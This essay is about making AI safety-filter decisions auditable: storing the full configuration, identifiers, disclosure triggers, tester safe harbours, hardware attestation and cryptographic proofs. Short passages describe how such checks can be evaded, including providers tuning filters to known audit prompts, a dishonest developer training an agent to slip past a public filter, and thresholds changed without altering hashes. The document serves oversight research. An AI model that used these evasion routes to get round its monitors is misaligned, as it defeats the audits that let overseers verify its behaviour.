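In an invented example, a nursing student in Dublin is revising with a chatbot. After two messages about paracetamol, the student asks, "How many would be dangerous?" A classifier takes all three messages and a written self-harm policy as input and gives a score of 0.57. This is above the 0.55 threshold, so a router sends the question to a small model instead of the main one. The small model refuses to answer and gives the number of an Irish helpline.

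A year later, the student's college asks an auditor whether the chatbot mistakes nursing questions for signs of self-harm. By then the provider has retrained the classifier, rewritten the policy and replaced both models. The table lists each field the provider stored and how the replay would go wrong without it.

| Field | Stored value | Replay without it |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 3 March 2026, 10:42:07 UTC | The auditor can't match the message to the provider's list of changes |
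| Region | Ireland | The refusal gives an American helpline |
| Complete input | All three messages | The last question alone scores 0.12 and gets through |
| Classifier | Hash of the weights | The 2027 classifier gives 0.31, so the question gets through |
| Policy text | Hash and a copy | The 2027 policy exempts medical education, so the score is 0.20 |
| Threshold | 0.55 | The score is 0.57 again, but the auditor can't tell whether that was a violation |
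| Original score | 0.57 | The auditor can't check that the replay worked |
| Routing rules | Violations go to the small model | The auditor tries the main model, which answers the question |
| Replying model | Hash of the weights | A newer model writes a different reply |
| System prompt | Hash and a copy | The small model doesn't mention a helpline |
| Temperature and random seed | 0.7 and 81 | The refusal has different wording |

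Lacking the old classifier is worse than lacking the seed. The auditor still gets a refusal without the seed, but without the old classifier might tell the college that the chatbot answers such questions, although it did not when the student asked.

An auditor who has every field can also change one thing at a time. If adding "I'm a nursing student" to the first message lowers the score to 0.30, the original score was probably higher because that context was missing.

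Real services may need more fields. Abraham and Bucknall's list of components includes the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and the amount of computation a model may spend on an answer. If a chatbot searches the web, the provider also has to save the search results, because the pages may change.

Most of the fields describe the configuration rather than the message, so the provider can store them once in a single file and use the file's hash as the configuration's identifier. Each message then needs less than 100 bytes of storage beyond its text. For a service that handles a billion messages a day, this extra storage is less than 37 terabytes a year, which fits on a few hard drives.

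### Identifiers in every response

The easiest proposal to implement would have providers return the configuration's identifier with each response, as Wikimedia's ORES did with its model versions. Auditors could pause a test when the identifier changed, and users who saved their responses could later show which configuration the provider had reported.

OpenAI's system fingerprints were hard to interpret because a new one might mean only a different server. A useful identifier would change only when the safety configuration changed, and the provider could put server details in a separate field.

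Replicate, one of the hosts on the Scorecard, already uses identifiers of this kind for models. According to Replicate's *Model versions*, retraining a model, fixing a bug or updating a dependency can all change its behaviour, so each creates a new version. In a sample response from Replicate's API, a version has a creation date and a 64-character identifier. Abraham and Bucknall found that these identifiers are content hashes and that customers can still run old versions. They found nothing equivalent at the other 15 companies they studied.

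Abraham and Bucknall write that an evaluator who saves the hash can later verify that Replicate is serving exactly the same files. This slightly overstates what the evaluator can verify, because a customer sees only the identifier Replicate returns, not the files on its servers. The hash also can't cover software that runs elsewhere, so if a model's code sends each message to another company's filter, that company can retrain the filter without changing the hash.

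An identifier can also be wrong by accident. If an engineer changed the threshold on a running server but not in the configuration file, the service would keep returning the old identifier. The provider can prevent this by having the server compute the identifier from the settings in use, but outsiders would still have to trust that the provider had done so.

### Keeping old versions for auditors

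A replay also requires the old filter's files, which the provider could keep for auditors only. Auditors would submit messages and receive scores but would not get the weights.

The provider might still lose interest or go out of business, so an outside custodian would be safer. Hartmann and colleagues want three academic associations (for computational linguistics, computing, and communication research) to set up a permanent working group that could take over tools that companies retire. They cite Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, as a precedent. It began at Meta, which transferred it to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. But Dynabench was a research project, and a company would probably be more reluctant to hand over a filter that resembles the one protecting its users today.

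A custodian could also check the deposited files by hashing them and comparing the result with the identifiers in users' saved responses. A match would show that the provider had deposited the configuration it named, but not that the servers had run it.

### Open-weight filters

A company can avoid depending on someone else's archive by using a filter with public weights, such as Meta's Llama Guard or OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. It can keep a copy for as long as it likes and give an auditor the same version.

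Both filters read a written policy, so a hash of the weights identifies only part of the filter. In the nursing example, a policy that exempted medical education lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.20 with the old weights. Hartmann and colleagues observe that users of such filters have versioned their policy prompts no more carefully than providers versioned models. A company can easily fix this by putting the policy and the weights' hash in the same configuration file and treating any edit as a new version.

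The company has to pay for its own hardware, and the filter may not be very good. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard 3 on examples from ToxicChat, a collection of conversations with a chatbot. It caught only 54 percent of the unsafe examples, and 41 percent of the examples it flagged were safe. A fixed copy would keep making the same mistakes, which would help a researcher compare results but would be a drawback for a school using the filter.

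### Three triggers for disclosure

Keeping a record doesn't settle when a provider should announce a change or test the system again. Regulations use words such as "material" and "substantial", whose meanings are easy to dispute. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers that are more specific.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again |
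| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move past a calibrated limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

In the invented audit at the start, raising the threshold nearly doubled the number of harmful messages the classifier missed. The component trigger would apply immediately if the threshold counts as part of the classifier, as it should. The capability trigger would probably apply too, if the safety test included enough borderline messages. The drift trigger might not, because a large set of ordinary prompts would contain few that the new threshold affected.

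The component trigger is the best of the three for safety filters, since nobody has to agree on how large a change in behaviour must be to count. For the other two, Abraham and Bucknall describe any numerical limits as illustrative and leave the choice to others. But the component trigger would create the most paperwork. A provider that edited its rules ten times a day would log 3,650 changes a year. Software can write the entries, and the provider could help readers find the important ones by marking any change that also set off the capability trigger.

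Abraham and Bucknall link the capability trigger to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, and the drift trigger to the Code of Practice. They name no existing law for the component trigger, so legislators might have to create a new duty. They expect providers to resist because of compliance costs, greater exposure to audits and loss of flexibility. All three triggers depend on the provider to run the tests or log the changes, so outsiders would still need to look for changes that a provider left out.

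### A safe harbour for testers

Outsiders who test an AI system may be breaking the provider's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a legal safe harbour for people who test AI systems in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. Abraham and Bucknall compare the safe harbour to existing protections in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblowing.

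If testers had to notify the provider in advance, the provider could recognise their accounts and treat them differently, so the notice should come after the test. A ban on testing for commercial purposes could exclude the paid firms that audit large platforms under the Digital Services Act.

A safe harbour would protect testers from lawsuits or deliberate bans, but automatic account restrictions like those in Codex are harder to deal with. The provider could exempt registered auditors, but their results might then differ from what ordinary users get. The safe harbour could instead allow testers to use several ordinary accounts.

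### Hardware attestation and public logs

Hardware can provide stronger evidence of what a server is running. The signed statements that Cai and colleagues tested rely on a method called attestation. As software loads into a sealed area called an enclave, the chip computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that the provider can't extract. A user's device can then compare the signed hash with a published one.

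Apple uses attestation for Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company publishes hashes of all the code on these servers in a log that it can add to but can't secretly edit. A user's device sends data only to servers whose signed hashes match a release in the log. Users had no comparable way to check that the live Grok service used the system prompt xAI had published.

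In June 2026, Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation there relies on at least two independent vendors for any component an attacker could use to steal user data. Compromising one vendor should therefore not be enough to fake the result. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. It also uses ordinary audits, and a report from Apple (2026) contains Ernst & Young's examination of its controls over how it sets up these servers.

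Private Cloud Compute is good evidence that attestation can work in a large commercial AI service. Apple designed it to protect privacy, though, and a provider would have to solve further problems to use the same approach for safety filters.

One difficulty is deciding what to hash. According to the headings listed by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, Apple's security guide has a section on settings that can change while a server is running and files that arrive from the cloud. If an AI provider stored its filter's threshold as such a setting, someone could change it from 0.55 to 0.70 without affecting the software's hash. To prevent this, the provider would have to include thresholds and policy text in the signed record.

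Users also need software that checks the signature. Apple makes both the servers and the devices that connect to them, but many people use chatbots in a web browser. Apple noted in 2024 that browsers had no widely available way to confirm which software a cloud service was running.

Even a perfect match doesn't mean that the software is secure or effective. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) warns that attestation can't rule out vulnerabilities or backdoors. If the logged filter misses half of all threats, attestation will still confirm that the server is running it.

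### Linking an audit to a reply

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation to link a model's test results to its later answers. The provider and the auditor load the encrypted model, test code and test data into an enclave, so neither has to show its material to the other. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result in a public log, along with hashes of the model and the test. Later users of the model receive a signed statement that connects the model, the audit result, their prompt and the reply. The paper suggests that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a statement in court to show that the model in control had passed its audit.

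The prototype ran a compressed version of a small Llama model at 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip, and cost about 48 times as much per token. Most of the extra cost came from using a general-purpose processor, while the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable graphics chips to cost as little as five times the ordinary price. Cai and colleagues' enclave slowed their model only slightly, so the prototype's cost is probably a poor guide to what a large provider would pay.

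Jin and colleagues apply the idea to filters. A developer puts an open-source filter in an enclave and loads a private AI agent behind it. For each reply, the chip signs a statement containing the hash of the filter's code and a hash of the user's message and the reply. The user can check that the filter ran, without seeing how the agent works.

In simulated attacks, Jin and colleagues altered the filter's code, the signed statement or the reply, and the check detected every attempt. Filtering and writing replies took 34 percent longer on average, and signing added a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.19 an hour instead of $0.01, which is affordable for one chatbot, but the same proportional increase would matter to a large company.

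However, the code inside the enclave in this experiment called Llama Guard through OpenRouter rather than running the model there. The signed statement therefore covered the instruction to call the filter but not the version of the filter that ran. Jin and colleagues leave it to users to decide whether to trust such outside services. To pin the whole filter, the developer would also have to run Llama Guard's weights in an enclave.

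Jin and colleagues also warn against advertising their method as proof of safety. The filter can make mistakes, and a dishonest developer can study its public code and train the agent to get around it.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust a chip's manufacturer. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), a provider publishes a hash of its model and sends a mathematical proof with each result. The user can check that the hashed model produced the result without learning anything else about the model. A provider could use the same method to prove that last year's classifier gave the nursing question a score of 0.57.

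The proof would not show that the live service had used that classifier for every message. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) gives the example of a bank that proves how a model calculated a credit score. The bank's auditor still needs separate evidence about the inputs and the system in use before certifying the bank.

These proofs are also slow, and Schnabl and colleagues describe them as orders of magnitude slower than enclaves. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) aims to detect, with less computation, a provider that commits to one model and uses another. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, puts zero-knowledge proofs in a category that needs roughly five to ten more years of research. That estimate may be too pessimistic for safety classifiers, which are often much smaller than the models they protect. Ansari also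 finds none of the paper's 20 monitoring, verification and enforcement methods adequate against a government that runs an AI service and wants to deceive its users.

### Do fixed configurations leave known holes open?

If someone publishes a working jailbreak after a customer pins the filter, the customer and its users are exposed until the customer moves to a newer version. This is a good reason for a provider to limit how long customers can pin a live filter, or to exempt urgent repairs from pinning, as CrowdStrike does when customers pause its updates.

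In the nursing example, the provider can repair the live filter on Monday night and keep Sunday's configuration for auditors, so the replay doesn't require pinning the live filter. Logging doesn't have to delay the repair either. Software can record the time, the new identifier and the affected component as the change takes effect. Staff can explain the change later, and a regulator might give them two weeks to do so.

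No existing design lets a customer keep a safety filter unchanged and also receive repairs to it. A hospital that spends a month testing its chatbot with a particular filter must either go without later repairs or use a filter it hasn't fully tested. It can repeat its most important tests after an urgent repair, but it has to accept some risk either way.

### Do published changes help attackers?

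Details of what a filter now catches can help people trying to evade it. The date of a change is less useful to them, because they can test whether an old trick still works.

A provider can publish the hash of a new filter configuration immediately and the contents later. It should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, so that nobody can work out the filter's threshold by guessing. When the provider publishes the file, including the random number, anyone can check it against the original hash, so the provider can't substitute a more flattering version.

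Apple does something similar with its server software. It logs the hash first and publishes the software within 90 days, or sooner if a relevant update comes out. The right delay for a filter depends on how long its contents would help an attacker. For example, a list of spam phrases may be harmless to publish after a month.

A policy that describes which virology questions are dangerous could remain sensitive for years. The provider could deposit it, sealed, with a third party such as a regulator, which would replay messages for investigators and report only the verdicts. The public would have to trust that third party, and an archive of several companies' filters would be an attractive target for hackers. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the sealed filter produced a particular verdict, but neither it nor any other existing design lets the public judge whether the hidden rules are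 sensible.

Providers have a good argument for hiding some of a filter's contents, sometimes for a long time. Hiding the fact that a filter has changed is much harder to defend, because it mainly inconveniences auditors and investigators.

### Storage and old hardware

Safety filters take up little storage. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, which take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. A provider that retrained a filter of that size every week and kept every version would add roughly 830 gigabytes a year. The main models can be far larger, but providers change their weights less often.

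Running an old filter is difficult because the provider has to preserve the serving software as well as the weights, and the original chips may no longer be available. On newer chips, small differences in arithmetic can change the filter's scores.

The provider can measure how accurate a replay is by storing the filter's scores for 1,000 reference texts and rescoring the texts before each replay. If none of the scores differs by more than 0.002, the auditor can be fairly confident that the nursing question, at 0.57, was above the threshold of 0.55. The auditor couldn't tell from the replay alone whether a message that originally scored 0.551 was above the threshold, and would have to rely on the stored score. The test can't bring back the original hardware, and keeping every generation of chips working would cost far more than storing the files.

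### Private messages

The complete input is the most sensitive field in the record. A provider that kept every conversation for years would hold people's medical questions, confessions and business secrets, which hackers or governments might obtain. Apple's Private Cloud Compute instead deletes each request after answering it, so Apple cannot replay past requests.

A provider could instead send the user's device a signed receipt with each reply, containing the time, the configuration's identifier and a hash of the conversation. The device would keep the receipt and the text, and the provider could delete its copy of the text. In a dispute, the user could produce both, and an investigator could check that they matched. The signed statements in *Attestable Audits* work in much the same way, and a user can choose to show one to a regulator. The receipt should leave out the classifier's score,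 because an attacker could use the score to reword a message step by step until it passed. An investigator can recover the score through a replay.

Receipts would have been useful to Adam Raine's parents, who found the chats on their son's devices. They would not help if the user had deleted everything or was the one who caused the harm. Someone who used Grok to undress a photograph of a classmate has a strong reason to destroy the evidence. In such cases, nobody can replay the message unless the provider has kept the input itself. The provider can still limit how long it keeps the text and who can read it.

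### Tuning filters to the tests

If regulators always use the same prompts to check whether a filter has changed, a provider can make sure the filter handles those prompts well. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests and giving qualified outsiders some prompts the provider never sees. They accept that this would reduce the problem without eliminating it.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) shows that a model can pass a cryptographic audit on test data its provider already knows and still perform badly in use. Auditors therefore need fresh test messages for each round, because they can't count on messages staying secret after sending them to a provider's servers.

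The component trigger is harder to game because it depends on whether the provider edited the filter, not on how the filter performs. A provider could still fail to log an edit. Attestation would make that difficult if the signed record covered the whole configuration and users' devices rejected any unlogged configuration, as Apple's devices do with unlogged server software.
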